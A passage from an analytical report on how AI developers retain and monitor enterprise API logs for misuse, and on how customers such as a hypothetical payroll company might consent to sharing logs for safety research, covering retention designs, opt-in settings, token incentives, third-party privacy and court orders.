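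odds of theft = (1 / 9,999) × 5^n

One request raises the probability of theft to about 0.05%, which is too low to act on, but six raise it to about 61%. A filter that keeps no record of earlier requests can't produce an estimate above about 0.05%.

The formula assumes that each request is independent evidence. This is false for the clerk whose local credit union closed, because one innocent cause explains all forty changes. A system that adds up evidence across requests could catch more thieves, but it could also wrongly flag this clerk with far more confidence than a single-request filter would. Researchers would need the whole series of logs to study this new kind of false alarm.

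A 30-day log window is also short for detecting payroll theft. A thief who diverts one wage payment each month leaves traces 28 to 31 days apart, so the window would hold only one or two of them. Anthropic's examples happen faster, so the window probably suits them better.

Anthropic reports that the more than 100 customers it heard from object mainly to the developer holding the text. A company that lets another supplier hold its data has to notify its own customers and update contracts, and it has internal rules for storing and auditing sensitive material. Some companies also work under rules about who may see certain information, such as privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports, and their own reviewers already have the training and clearance that Anthropic's lack.

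CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* goes further, reporting that banks, healthcare providers and law firms couldn't adopt the models because storing proprietary data violates GDPR requirements. This is too strong as a general statement of law, because the GDPR limits why and for how long a company keeps personal data but doesn't forbid a processor from keeping any. The contractual objection is sounder. If the payroll company has promised the bakery that no AI supplier will keep its payslips, 30 days of retention breaks that promise even if the GDPR allows it.

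Stored text can also leak, and governments can demand it, but a developer cannot hand over text it has deleted. OpenAI received 146 government requests for the content of users' data in the first half of 2026. That is a small number for a company of its size, and some of those requests may not have led to disclosure.

The two sides agree that detection across requests needs some kind of memory. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, makes this point in the Chinese trade publication CBINEWS (*OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用*, 2026). In 2026 the two sides disagreed about who should hold that memory and who should be able to read it.

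### From the 30-day rule to customer storage

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic began requiring 30 days of data retention for Claude Fable 5, which any commercial customer could use, and Claude Mythos 5, which it limited to approved partners. It calls these Covered Models, a term for models whose capabilities create an elevated risk if misused. The rule applied on every platform that offered them, including Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. In practice it affected only customers with zero data retention (ZDR), since Anthropic's other customers already had some retention.

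By default, nobody at Anthropic can read the retained text. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag, and a log that they can't alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it.

A ZDR customer could keep ZDR for older models and set up a separate workspace with retention for the new ones. The payroll company could have left its payslip assistant on an older model and let its programmers use Fable 5. Researchers would then have had access to a month of the company's code, but not to its payroll questions.

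OpenAI responded on 19 August with a preview of Private Safety Processing, its system for checking related requests. The text of the requests stays in storage the customer controls, and OpenAI's staff see only an alert's category and severity. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted the plan with Anthropic's rule. OpenAI said in its announcement that some recent deployments had required customers to let their provider keep sensitive content. The company promised a first rollout and a technical white paper in September.

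Anthropic announced a similar design, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September. Customers can keep the text in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic for serious misuse and send any flags to the customer. Customer storage, customer keys and fully automated review are three separate options, so choosing customer storage alone may not rule out review by Anthropic's staff.

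CX Today's headline about Anthropic dropping its retention requirement is misleading. The Stack reported that customers must still store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor. The 30-day default also remains for Covered Models, which have included Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 since 9 November.

Anthropic offered eligible customers temporary ZDR on its Fable models while they waited for the new system. Anthropic's *Covered Models* limits this to a customer's "own internal business applications". The payroll assistant wouldn't qualify, because the company sells it to bakeries. Some products built on Claude may extend ZDR to their own business customers, but only under terms agreed with Anthropic. Anthropic may change or withdraw the temporary arrangement, including in response to misuse.

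Both companies have since begun releasing their systems. According to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, an article by the AI consultancy Convective, OpenAI started rolling out Private Safety Processing to API customers in phases on 22 September. OpenAI now lists it among its retention controls and refers customers to an appendix of the white paper, so that paper has been published. Kovacs reported in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (2026) that Enterprise Frontier Safeguards entered public beta in late November. Eligible customers can use it directly from Anthropic or through Amazon's and Google's clouds, and Pogorelec lists Microsoft Foundry support as still to come.

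### Four places to keep a log

These systems and the older arrangements follow four designs. The last row of the table describes the version that OpenAI previewed in August, when it was still in development.

| Design | Who can read the content | Who receives alerts | How long it lasts | Can the customer donate a log later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer-held | Approved staff at the developer, usually after a flag | The developer | Usually 30 days, longer if flagged | Yes, until deletion; the developer has the text and needs permission to use it |
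| Cloud-provider-held | The cloud provider's authorised staff, sometimes also the developer's | The cloud provider, sometimes also the developer | About 30 days for the most capable models | Only if the provider releases it or the customer has its own copy |
| Customer-held | People the customer authorises; automated monitoring systems | The customer; OpenAI also sees category and severity | 30 days in OpenAI's system; set by the customer in Anthropic's, according to The Stack | Yes, if the customer acts before the log expires |
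| Developer-held under customer keys | The customer; OpenAI's automated systems but not its staff | The customer; OpenAI also sees category and severity | No period given in the preview | Yes, while both the log and the key exist |

The second design is the least uniform. Under Anthropic's June rule, text that a customer sends through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud stays in that provider's cloud. But under the Google terms described earlier, Anthropic can receive Fable 5 logs too, so where a log is stored doesn't determine who may read it. In the November beta, Amazon and Google run the safeguards themselves on Bedrock and Google Cloud, and all the data stays in their environments. Anthropic might then have no logs to study, and perhaps would receive no alerts either.

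Customers largely control some of the data held in the cloud. Several features of Microsoft's Azure service store responses or conversation threads in the customer's own part of the cloud, where the customer can delete them at any time. Anthropic advises Bedrock customers to save prompts and answers in a private storage bucket for evaluation. Both arrangements leave the customer with text it could donate for research, although neither was built for that purpose.

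The fourth design depends on how the keys work. In OpenAI's existing key-management product, a data key encrypts the content, and a master key in the customer's own key-management service protects the data key. OpenAI's computers can process the text only while the customer's service lets them unlock it, but they then process it in readable form, which is necessary to check it for misuse. Customer keys therefore protect against unauthorised reading and against demands that the developer can't meet without the customer, but not against access by the developer's software.

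Losing the key has the same effect as deleting the log. OpenAI warns that if a customer stops using its own keys, the data already encrypted with them becomes permanently inaccessible. Routine key rotation doesn't cause this. A customer planning to donate logs under this design has to copy them out before retiring the key.

OpenAI's Private Retention may not fit the fourth design, although it looks similar. OpenAI encrypts the logs and promises that people won't read them, but doesn't say in its documentation that the customer holds the keys. If OpenAI holds them, the customer is relying on the company to keep its promise.

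### Donating a log after an alert

A company can donate only logs that someone has kept. With plain ZDR, the payroll company may still have its own chat history, but that probably shows only the clerk's question and the answer, without the payslips and standing instructions that the software added. Anthropic would have the classifier's result without the text. To study the false alarm, researchers would need the full request, the classifier's result and an identifier to match them, so the payroll company would have to start saving full requests before anything went wrong.

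If the company keeps its own logs, it can find out what they contain before it has to decide whether researchers may see them. Suppose the monitoring system flags the forty bank changes. It creates what Anthropic calls a Safety Case, an alert that contains no prompts or answers, and the payroll company's security staff look up the logs in their own storage. They call the bakery's clerk, learn that the credit union has closed and mark the alert as false.

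By contrast, a company that signs a general agreement in advance gives permission for logs that don't exist yet. It can't know whether next month's flagged logs will contain a bank change or a garnished wage and a cancer diagnosis. Deciding log by log is much easier to justify to Maria, and it gives researchers the verdict of somebody who knows why the clerk made the request, which they otherwise lack.

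Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer has to staff the alert queue. Checking all 1,090 flagged logs from the earlier example, at five minutes each, would take the payroll company about 91 hours a month, more than half of a full-time job. A system that groups related requests into cases would raise fewer alerts. The customer also pays its cloud provider for storage, although Anthropic doesn't charge for the safeguards.

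These systems also might not detect payroll fraud. Anthropic's examples of signals its automated review checks for are offensive cyber or biological capabilities and stolen or leaked credentials. It mentions fraud as a common form of misuse but doesn't list it among those signals. A payroll company interested in fraud research might have to run its own detector over the stored logs.

Choosing case by case also brings back the problem of customers sharing only the logs they want to contest. The payroll company has little reason to share a log in which its employee stole from a client. An agreement could reduce this bias by having the company decide whether to share the logs for a random sample of alerts and report how many it withheld.

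The customer has limited time to decide. According to Convective's description of OpenAI's implementation guide, each stored record expires after 30 days, and the customer must not set its storage to delete records sooner. If someone diverts a baker's wages on 1 March and the baker notices on payday, 31 March, the log is about to expire. The company would need to copy flagged cases to a separate store with a longer retention period and have a good reason for keeping the payslips in them.

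The two systems also seem to keep different material in the customer's storage, which affects what researchers could do with it. In Anthropic's system, the customer stores its inputs and outputs, so the payroll company could draw a random sample from the whole month. According to Convective, OpenAI's system stores an interaction only if a safety classifier refers it or a sampling policy selects it.

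That sampling could supply the random unflagged logs needed for research on missed misuse. If a policy picked 1% of the payroll company's requests at random, about 10,000 would go into the company's storage each month, enough after three months for the 30,000-log sample in the earlier example. Convective doesn't report the sampling rate or whether the selection is random. If it isn't random, researchers would need to know each log's chance of selection.

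The payroll company may also be unable to open those records without help. According to Convective, OpenAI's key alone can't decrypt them if the customer has turned on its own keys. The customer's key might be enough, or reading a record might take both. A customer that wants to donate logs should test whether it can open them before it needs to.

### What researchers can learn from alerts alone

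Automated systems that monitor customer traffic without any developer employee reading it might make donated logs unnecessary for research. From the categories and severities of alerts, a developer can see that alerts for stolen credentials doubled in October, or that one customer's alert rate is ten times that of similar customers, and it can suspend an account. Neither company's announcement gives a detection rate or a false-alarm rate for its new system, so outsiders can't tell from the announcements how well either system works, even for monitoring.

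A developer that receives only alerts cannot tell how many are correct. In the earlier example, the classifier flagged 1,090 requests, of which 90 were harmful. If 900 had been harmful, the developer would have received the same 1,090 alerts. Under Anthropic's design, the customer's own staff check each alert, so the developer learns the result only if the customer shares it.

Even just a verdict on each alert would help the developer a great deal. If the payroll company reported that 90 alerts were real and 1,000 were false, the developer could calculate that 8% of its alerts were correct without seeing any payslips. It wouldn't know what set off the 1,000 false ones. A short reason with each verdict, such as "authorised bulk bank change", might reveal the most common cause, but only if the customer's staff thought to record it.

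Like a programme limited to flagged logs, these reports would contain nothing about the ten harmful requests the classifier missed. Even a new scheme that does raise an alert may be hard to recognise, because the alert must be filed under an existing category, and that label can hide what is new about the scheme.

A developer could learn more from the stored text, without anyone reading it, by running a second classifier over the same logs and counting the disagreements. If the second classifier cleared 700 of the 1,090 flagged requests, somebody would still have to read some of the 700 to find out which classifier was wrong. The developer would also need permission to use the monitoring system this way. Pogorelec reports that provider-side access to conversations under Anthropic's system is restricted to automated safety monitoring, and that Anthropic doesn't use the information to train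 models or classifiers.

Engineers may eventually make such studies both useful and private, for example with confidential computing, which processes data in hardware that even its operator can't look into. Tetali, an OpenAI engineer who leads work on private infrastructure, argues in his talk *Improving Safety with Privacy* that these methods can support strong safeguards without routine human access. The challenges he lists include appeals and incidents, which usually require someone to read what was written.

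For now, alerts are enough to run a monitoring system but not to find out why it fails. Finding out would not take much more evidence. If the payroll company told the developer whether each alert was correct and donated fifty of the false alarms with the names removed, the developer would know how often its classifier was wrong and have a fair idea of why.

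## Choosing what customers opt in to

The three developers' standard opt-ins share a project's entire traffic, a company's coding sessions or a hand-picked dataset, and all of them permit training. An administrator at the payroll company who wants to help safety researchers will find these settings first, but none of the developers has a ready-made setting for donating fifty false alarms.

### The settings an administrator finds

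OpenAI has three data-sharing switches, all off by default. One lets a customer's staff send feedback from the Playground, a page for trying out prompts. Another shares fine-tuning data (examples for adapting a model) and evaluations (tests the customer runs on a model). The broadest shares the inputs and outputs of ordinary API traffic. An organisation's owner can turn on each switch for all projects or only selected ones.

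OpenAI uses the shared data to identify usage patterns, measure model quality, and inform future evaluation and training. Some of that resembles safety research, but a customer can't opt in to the measurement without also opting in to the training. OpenAI also asks customers not to share sensitive, confidential or proprietary information, which rules out a project whose requests contain payslips. The payroll company could at most turn on sharing for a separate project that answers questions about how to use its software.

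Anthropic's *About the Development Partner Program* describes an arrangement for sharing Claude Code sessions that run through Anthropic's own API. The arrangement doesn't cover the chat apps or API calls unrelated to Claude Code, so the payslip assistant's traffic isn't included. An administrator with authority to make agreements joins by clicking a button on the console's data retention page. Organisations that pay by invoice don't see the button and have to ask their account executive.

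The programme applies to every member of the organisation. Anthropic tells them all that the organisation has joined, but a programmer who objects cannot opt out individually. Anthropic can train on the sessions and keeps them for up to two years, even if the organisation leaves in the meantime. Code is usually less personal than a payslip, but a programmer who debugs a tax calculation using a real person's record will include that person's data in the session.

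Google lets customers choose individual logs to share. According to Google's *Logs and datasets*, an administrator turns on logging for a project, filters the logs and saves the ones they select as a dataset, which they can then share with Google. Logs in a dataset don't expire, but Google limits each project to 1,000 of them by default, so one month's 1,090 flagged payroll logs wouldn't fit.

Once the payroll company shares a dataset, Google's terms for unpaid services apply, so human reviewers may read the logs and Google may train on them. Google first disconnects the logs from the company's account, API key and project. This hides the company's identity, but not Maria's name if it appears in the text. Google also tells customers not to include personal information.

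The launch announcement, *New tools in Google AI Studio to explore, debug and share logs* (Odoom and Wiltberger, 2025), presents sharing as optional, but Google's data policy mentions an "option to opt-out during dataset creation". An administrator creating a dataset only for internal tests should check the sharing option before saving.

Other Google products have broader settings. Google's *Configure prompt and response sharing for Gemini Cloud Assist* describes one for an assistant that helps people manage Google Cloud systems. That setting shares the prompts and responses of every user in a project for product improvement.

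### Feedback from a single employee

Employees can also share a conversation without an administrator's approval. If someone on the payroll company's support team pastes Maria's payslip into Claude for Work, gets a poor answer and clicks the thumbs-down button, Anthropic stores the entire conversation for up to five years and may use it for research and training. By comparison, it may keep a conversation flagged as a violation for up to two years.

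Anthropic removes the link to the user's and customer's IDs before using the feedback. It also leaves out raw content from connected services such as Google Drive, but keeps text that the employee has copied into the conversation. Owners of Team and Enterprise plans can turn the buttons off. In OpenAI's Playground, by contrast, the thumbs-down button appears only after an owner enables it. An employee who clicks it can choose to share the conversation up to that point, including any uploaded files.

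Feedback is useful for finding bad answers, since a clerk whose honest request was blocked has a reason to complain. But it is a poor source of evidence about misuse, because a thief who got the assistant to redirect someone's wages has no reason to report it.

### The customers missing from the sample

Accounts with ZDR cannot use OpenAI's sharing settings or join Anthropic's programme, and Enterprise customers cannot use OpenAI's broadest setting either. The ZDR exclusion is sensible, because a developer that has promised to keep nothing would cause confusion by also collecting logs. But the exclusion means researchers who rely on these programmes will see little traffic from banks, hospitals and law firms.

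The exclusion can also cover traffic that isn't sensitive. OpenAI and Anthropic both let customers set retention separately for different parts of an account, but they describe eligibility for sharing at the level of the whole account. If the payroll company gets ZDR to protect payslips, it may become ineligible to share coding sessions that contain no payslips. It would have to ask whether a separate account would let it share them.

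Collecting more logs from the remaining customers doesn't fix the gap. Suppose that 20% of a developer's business traffic is under ZDR, and that a filter wrongly blocks 0.5% of those requests and 0.1% of the rest. The overall rate is then

0.2 × 0.5% + 0.8 × 0.1% = 0.18%

Researchers who see only the eligible traffic will measure a false-alarm rate of 0.1% whether they read ten thousand logs or ten million. These rates are invented, and the real difference may be smaller or even reversed. But false-alarm rates vary widely by subject, as the tests of weapons and hacking filters showed, and a hospital's questions are unlikely to resemble a hobbyist's.

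ZDR customers could supply some of the missing data themselves. A bank that keeps its own logs could count its false alarms and report the total, or donate a few logs under a separate agreement. A developer that wants a representative sample should ask for this, because these customers can't volunteer through the settings.

### Four units of consent

Administrators can agree to share all of a company's traffic, selected projects, automatically flagged logs, or individual logs that someone has reviewed. The table applies each option to the payroll company, assuming that the company could separate out 50,000 monthly requests about how to use its software, or review 50 alerts a month at 20 minutes each.

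| What one decision covers | Logs per month | Research value | Company's effort | Exposure | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 1,000,000 | High; includes misuse that filters missed | Very low | Every payslip in a request | Which companies agree |
| Selected projects | 50,000 | Depends on the project | Separating the traffic | Low if the project has no payslips | Risky work left out |
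| Flagged logs | 1,090 | High for false alarms, none for misses | Low once set up | Mostly honest people labelled as suspects | Only what the classifier catches |
| Reviewed logs | 50 | High for the causes of false alarms | About 17 hours | Fifty logs that staff have read | What the company withholds |

Sharing all traffic gives researchers the most data and requires the least work. But if a company's programmers later add sick notes to the assistant's prompts, those notes will also go to the researchers unless someone remembers to change the setting.

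Selecting which projects to share is a good way to keep payslips out, but it also tends to exclude the logs that interest researchers. Logs from the software-help project might show that the assistant invents menu options, but they would contain few attempts to steal wages, because thieves need the part of the product that changes bank details. The company could share logs from that part instead, but doing so would expose the bank details.

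Flagged logs are only about 0.1% of the traffic, but about 1,000 of the 1,090 belong to people who did nothing wrong, and each arrives marked as possible fraud. The clerk at the bakery might mind that more than having an ordinary question shared. If the company waited two weeks before each transfer, its staff could correct the labels or hold a log back, with little inconvenience to the researchers.

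Reviewing logs individually takes the most work per log, but it gives researchers an explanation along with the text. It also lets the company hide cases. A random draw of 50 alerts would contain about four real frauds on average. If the company withheld those four without saying so because they involved its own employees, the developer would receive 46 false alarms and might conclude that the classifier is never right. If the company reported that it had withheld four, the developer would know that between 0% and 8% of the sampled alerts were correct, and the company wouldn't have to reveal anything else about the four cases.

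For the payroll company, reviewed logs drawn at random from the alerts are the best choice. They address a problem the company itself has, and there are few enough for someone to read them all, although they won't reveal missed frauds.

### Sharing a log to win an appeal

Customers can already consent to sharing single, reviewed logs under OpenAI's Private Safety Processing. If the payroll company shared the log of the forty bank changes to appeal a penalty, it would already have investigated the case and know exactly what it was handing over.

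A customer's choice to share its logs isn't entirely free. If OpenAI has restricted a payroll company's account, thousands of small employers may be waiting to run payroll. OpenAI's *Transparency and content moderation* explains that OpenAI may reconsider a decision if the customer provides more information. Sharing the log may be the only convincing way to show that the request that led to the restriction was innocent.

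A company in that position would probably also agree to research use if the request were on the appeal form. OpenAI should therefore ask only after deciding the appeal, and should make clear that refusing won't affect the account.

Appeals are also a very unusual sample. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic banned about 690,000 accounts, received 35,000 appeals and overturned 1,000 bans. If those appeals all concerned bans from the same period, about 5% of the banned users appealed, and about 3% of those appeals succeeded.

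Anthropic made about 20,000 mistakes if it was wrong equally often about the users who didn't appeal, and 1,000 if it was right about all of them. The appeals can't show which figure is closer, because users may not appeal if they know they broke the rules, or if they are innocent but would rather open another account. Most of these users were probably consumers. Businesses have more to lose and may appeal more often, but their appeals would still leave out every customer that didn't think appealing was worth the effort.

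### What the free tokens are worth

OpenAI rewards eligible organisations that turn on input-and-output sharing with free daily tokens, the word fragments that developers use to measure and bill text. Organisations in usage tiers 3 to 5, the higher levels of API customer, get up to 1 million tokens a day on a group of larger models and up to 10 million on a group of smaller ones. Those in tiers 1 and 2 get up to a quarter of those amounts.

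The value depends on the model and on the mix of input and output tokens, which have different prices. Suppose each payroll request uses 2,700 input tokens and 300 output tokens. In August, OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*, gave prices for the three GPT-5.6 models, the newest in the offer as OpenAI described it in early September. The promotional price for the largest, GPT-5.6 Sol, ended on 30 November. The table uses Sol's earlier price, from *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum.

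| Model | Free tokens per day | Price per million tokens, input / output | Daily value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 million | $5 / $30 | $7.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 10 million, shared with Luna | $2 / $12 | $30.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 10 million, shared with Terra | $0.20 / $1.20 | $3.00 |

A customer that used up both allowances on Sol and Terra every day would save $37.50 a day, or $1,125 in a 30-day month. A customer in tier 1 or 2 would save about $281 a month. These are upper estimates, because OpenAI charges much less for input that it has recently processed and cached, such as the payroll company's standing instructions. The offer also excludes tool use.

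If the payroll company ran its whole assistant on Terra, it would use 3 billion tokens a month, which would cost $9,000 at full price. The free tokens would save the company a tenth of that, or $900. In return, OpenAI would receive all 1,000,000 logs, for less than a tenth of a cent each. The company would save the same $900 by sharing a project with only 100,000 requests a month, so it gains nothing by sharing more than the allowance covers.

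It could save far more by switching to a newer model, without sharing anything. The November version of OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists GPT-6.1 Terra at $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens. Running the assistant on that model would cost $4,200 a month, a saving of $4,800. OpenAI may since have added GPT-6 models to the offer, but if OpenAI put GPT-6.1 Terra in the group of smaller models, the free tokens would be worth only $420 a month.

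OpenAI offers smaller rewards for turning on its other data-sharing switches. Customers that share evaluations get up to seven free runs a week. Those that share data from reinforcement fine-tuning, which trains a model by scoring its answers, pay less to use the resulting model. But OpenAI has closed fine-tuning to new users, so a company starting now cannot get this discount.

The free tokens could also end before the sharing does. According to *Good News! Extended*, a notice on the developer forum, OpenAI began the offer in December 2024 and first planned to end it in April 2025. It now promises 30 days' notice before ending the offer. OpenAI doesn't say it would turn off sharing when the tokens stop, so an administrator should assume the setting would stay on.

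### Does payment make the consent less free?

A discount doesn't invalidate a company's agreement. Businesses trade data for money all the time, and $900 a month off a $9,000 bill is unlikely to overwhelm anyone's judgement. A more serious objection is that the company gets the money while Maria and the clerk bear the risk. The manager who turns on sharing may also be the one whose budget benefits from the discount.

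The payment also affects who joins. A two-person start-up might care about $281 a month, but a bank won't, so the offer adds to the shortage of large, regulated customers. OpenAI pays by volume, so a company that shared fifty explained false alarms would earn almost nothing, although safety researchers would learn more from them than from another 50,000 ordinary requests.

For safety research, a developer would do better to pay for the customer's staff time. At $40 an hour, reviewing the fifty alerts would cost the payroll company about $670 a month. The payment should be the same whether the logs make the developer's filter look good or bad, and it shouldn't depend on whether the company allows training.

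### When a better model comes with conditions

Access to a more capable model can put much more pressure on a customer than a few free tokens can. When Anthropic made 30-day retention a condition of using Fable 5, customers with zero data retention had to accept it or stay on older models.

In a risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors didn't follow. Its willingness to take that risk is some evidence that it wanted the text in order to catch attacks spread over many requests, rather than to make money. Anthropic has also denied that it wanted the data for training.

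Critics objected to the change in terms as well as the storage. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* noted that the requirement overrode existing zero-retention agreements, and that Anthropic alone decided how its safeguards worked. A customer that had negotiated zero retention and built a product around it could reasonably wonder what the next model would require. Anthropic later offered customer-held storage, so the objections had some effect.

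OpenAI's Daybreak programme gives approved customers models that refuse fewer cybersecurity requests. In April, VPNCentral's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations* reported that some capabilities might carry extra restrictions for uses OpenAI couldn't see, such as those under ZDR. The current terms don't require customers to give up ZDR, and OpenAI approves Daybreak and ZDR separately. To use GPT-6 Cyber, the newest specialised model, in a ZDR project, a customer must set up Private Safety Processing. The customer keeps ZDR but must accept automated monitoring across requests and store the records itself.

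Such access can be very useful to a security team. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of advanced requests, such as finding ways around a login system. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% of them, compared with 1.5% for the standard GPT-5.6 Sol. A professional security team would find it hard to turn down the specialised model, even if it disliked the conditions.

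OpenAI says it sets the conditions because models with reduced safeguards carry more risk from misuse and from the models' own misbehaviour. This is a convincing reason for the monitoring condition. If a model no longer refuses dangerous requests, something else has to catch a customer who shouldn't have been approved, or someone using an approved customer's stolen password. OpenAI also checks identities and restricts how customers may use the models, but it doesn't expect its application checks to stop all misuse.

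The same reasoning doesn't justify requiring customers to share logs for research, and OpenAI's published Daybreak terms don't require it. But OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* requires applicants to be willing to provide further information after they get access. If OpenAI asked about a particular log, a customer that depended on the model might find it hard to refuse.

One way to judge whether a customer consents freely is to ask what it would lose by refusing. If the payroll company can decline to take part in research and keep the same model at the same price, it has a real choice. If it would lose the model, the developer should call participation a condition of service and explain why the service needs it. Similarly, under European law, a person's consent is less likely to count as freely given when a company makes a service depend on data use that the service doesn't need.

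The payroll company faces little of this pressure. Its assistant doesn't need the most capable model to explain a deduction, and OpenAI doesn't allow Daybreak in customer-facing products, so only the company's internal security team could apply to use it.

### A procedure for the payroll company

The company should first find out what it already shares. It should turn off OpenAI's three switches for any project that handles payslips, disable the feedback buttons in Claude for Work and check whether anyone has shared a dataset with Google. Then it should write down what it wants researchers to find out, such as why a filter flags honest bulk changes of bank details as theft. Researchers need only false alarms and a little context to answer that question, so the company can offer 50 randomly chosen alerts a month from its own storage.

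An executive with authority to bind the company should approve the arrangement, on the advice of the heads of security and privacy. The account owner can operate the settings, but neither the account owner nor the engineering manager whose bill would shrink should make the decision alone. For each batch, someone in security should record whether the alert was right, and someone in privacy should be able to veto any log. The company should also ask each employer, such as the bakery, for permission before including its logs, and exclude the logs of any employer that doesn't reply.

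The company should never share logs that contain health information, court-ordered deductions or passwords, or logs connected with a legal dispute or a police investigation. These exclusions will distort the sample a little. For example, if sick pay often sets off the filter, researchers won't discover this from logs that don't mention sick pay. The company should therefore report how many logs it excluded and why. If it reports that it excluded 12 of 50 logs, nine of them for health information, researchers will know roughly what they are missing without learning anything about any one person.

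Staff and clerks should hear about the arrangement before the first transfer. A short notice inside the product would work better than a new paragraph in the privacy policy, which few clerks will read. The notice should name the developer and explain what the researchers will study, how long they will keep the logs, whether the developer may train on them and how to object. It should also say that a flag isn't an accusation, because clerks who fear that an odd request will get them into trouble may stop using the assistant for legitimate work.

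Permission should expire after six months unless the same people renew it. They should reconsider it sooner if the developer changes its terms, if a reward begins or ends, or if programmers add a new kind of record to the prompts. Withdrawing permission later may not retrieve data the company has already shared. Under storage terms like those of Anthropic's programme, a log sent on the last day of the six months could remain with the developer for another two years. The company should therefore start with a batch of fifty logs and ask the researchers what they learned before sending a second.

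## Duties to people who appear in the logs

A batch of fifty logs can contain information about far more than fifty people, since one log, the request to change bank details, covered forty employees. The payroll company has agreed to share the batch and the bakery may have agreed too, but nobody has asked the employees.

### Who appears in payroll logs

Employees of the payroll company's clients appear most often, because the software adds their payslips to the prompts. Their relatives appear through deductions and benefits. A child-support order can name a former partner and a child, and a benefits form may list a spouse's date of birth. Job applicants appear when a manager asks what a candidate would take home on a certain salary. A candidate who doesn't get the job may never have heard of the payroll company, and the employer has no reason to write to her again.

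Flagged logs can also contain accusations. The suspect may be the employee who typed the request or someone that employee named. Suppose a manager asks the assistant whether Tom, a delivery driver, has been padding his overtime. Tom doesn't know that anyone asked, and the manager may be wrong.

Clerks also paste in information that belongs to organisations, such as a bank login, a list of planned redundancies or the formula for a sales bonus. The GDPR does not protect companies, so the bakery has to rely on its contract with the payroll company and on trade-secret law, which generally protects information only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Passwords are more urgent, because anyone who reads one can use it until somebody changes it.

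### How often chat logs contain personal details

*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) reports that a language model checked 1,242,109 user messages for twenty kinds of disclosure and found personal information in 428,865 of them, or 34.5%. Only about 2% of the flagged messages contained personal identifiers. The researchers read a sample of 200 messages themselves and found personal details in everyday requests for help with money, relationships and health.

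*Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports that a classifier detected explicit personal health information in 38,165 of 179,057 ChatGPT conversations, or about 21%. Only 632 conversations, or about 0.35%, contained a direct clinical identifier such as a patient number. Most of the health information is therefore in ordinary sentences, which a filter for number formats would miss.

Both studies mainly concern what users reveal about themselves. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) comes closer to measuring how often third parties appear, reporting information about family or friends in 12.8% of turns, slightly more than health information (11.7%) or business and project information (11.5%). Users who treated ChatGPT as a companion revealed personal information in more than 35% of turns, compared with 18–20% for those who used it as an assistant or adviser.

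The three rates aren't comparable, because one study counted messages, another conversations and the third turns. None of the studies measured a business product like the payroll assistant, whose software inserts a payslip whether or not the clerk reveals anything. For questions about someone's pay, the true rate must be close to 100%. It should be much lower in the separate project for questions about how to use the software, but even a tenth of the 34.5% rate would be 1,725 of that project's 50,000 monthly requests.

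Automated removal of personal data doesn't catch everything. WildChat's creators ran software to remove names and email addresses before publishing its conversations, but *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) reports that later researchers still found sensitive data. The creators then removed more. Unlike Maria, WildChat's users had agreed to publication.

### What can go wrong

A research copy gives thieves another place to steal from. If a log donated for research on payroll fraud includes Maria's payslip, it shows where she works, what she earns and perhaps where her wages go. That is enough for a thief to write a convincing email asking the bakery where she works to pay her wages into a new account.

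Mistaken flags create a different risk. If a wrongly flagged log leaks, or someone forwards it to the bakery, the clerk may have to explain herself to an employer who has seen only the label. The payroll company can correct the label in its own records, but that won't change the copies.

If a developer trains a model on the logs, the model may later reproduce parts of them. In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to output a real person's name, email address and phone number from its training data. Models memorise repeated text more readily, and a payroll log repeats much of the same information every month. Training a fraud classifier is much less risky than training a model that writes text, because the classifier returns only a score.

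### Chat logs in court

A court can make a developer keep logs it had promised to delete. In May 2025, Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in the New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI, ordered the company to preserve output logs it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI said that the order covered most ChatGPT accounts and API customers without zero data retention, but not ChatGPT Enterprise. A payroll company using the ordinary API would have lost its 30-day deletion limit because of a lawsuit it wasn't part of. The duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September 2025, but those already saved remained available for the case.

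The court also ordered OpenAI to hand over logs. According to Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT*, the news organisations first asked for 120 million conversations, and OpenAI negotiated the number down to 20 million. In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld her order in January 2026. The judges relied on the smaller sample, the removal of identities and a confidentiality order to protect users. OpenAI said the sample contained only consumer conversations, but a court could apply the same reasoning to business logs.

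In July 2026, the news organisations asked the court to sanction OpenAI for deleting conversations and hiding its ability to search them, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. Сизов reports that they also allege OpenAI redacted the sample so heavily that the court called it unusable. OpenAI rejects the accusations and says it was protecting users, according to 24matins' *La guerre du copyright entre la presse américain et OpenAI* (2026). In early November, the publishers were still waiting for a summary judgment ruling, which could decide the copyright claims without a trial, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

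A research archive is more exposed to court orders to disclose data than an abuse-monitoring log because it usually lasts longer. A developer that deletes a log after 30 days will have no log to hand over if a demand arrives in the third month. A research copy with a two-year limit will still exist, and a promise of confidentiality won't stop a court from ordering its disclosure.

### Is safety research compatible with payroll?

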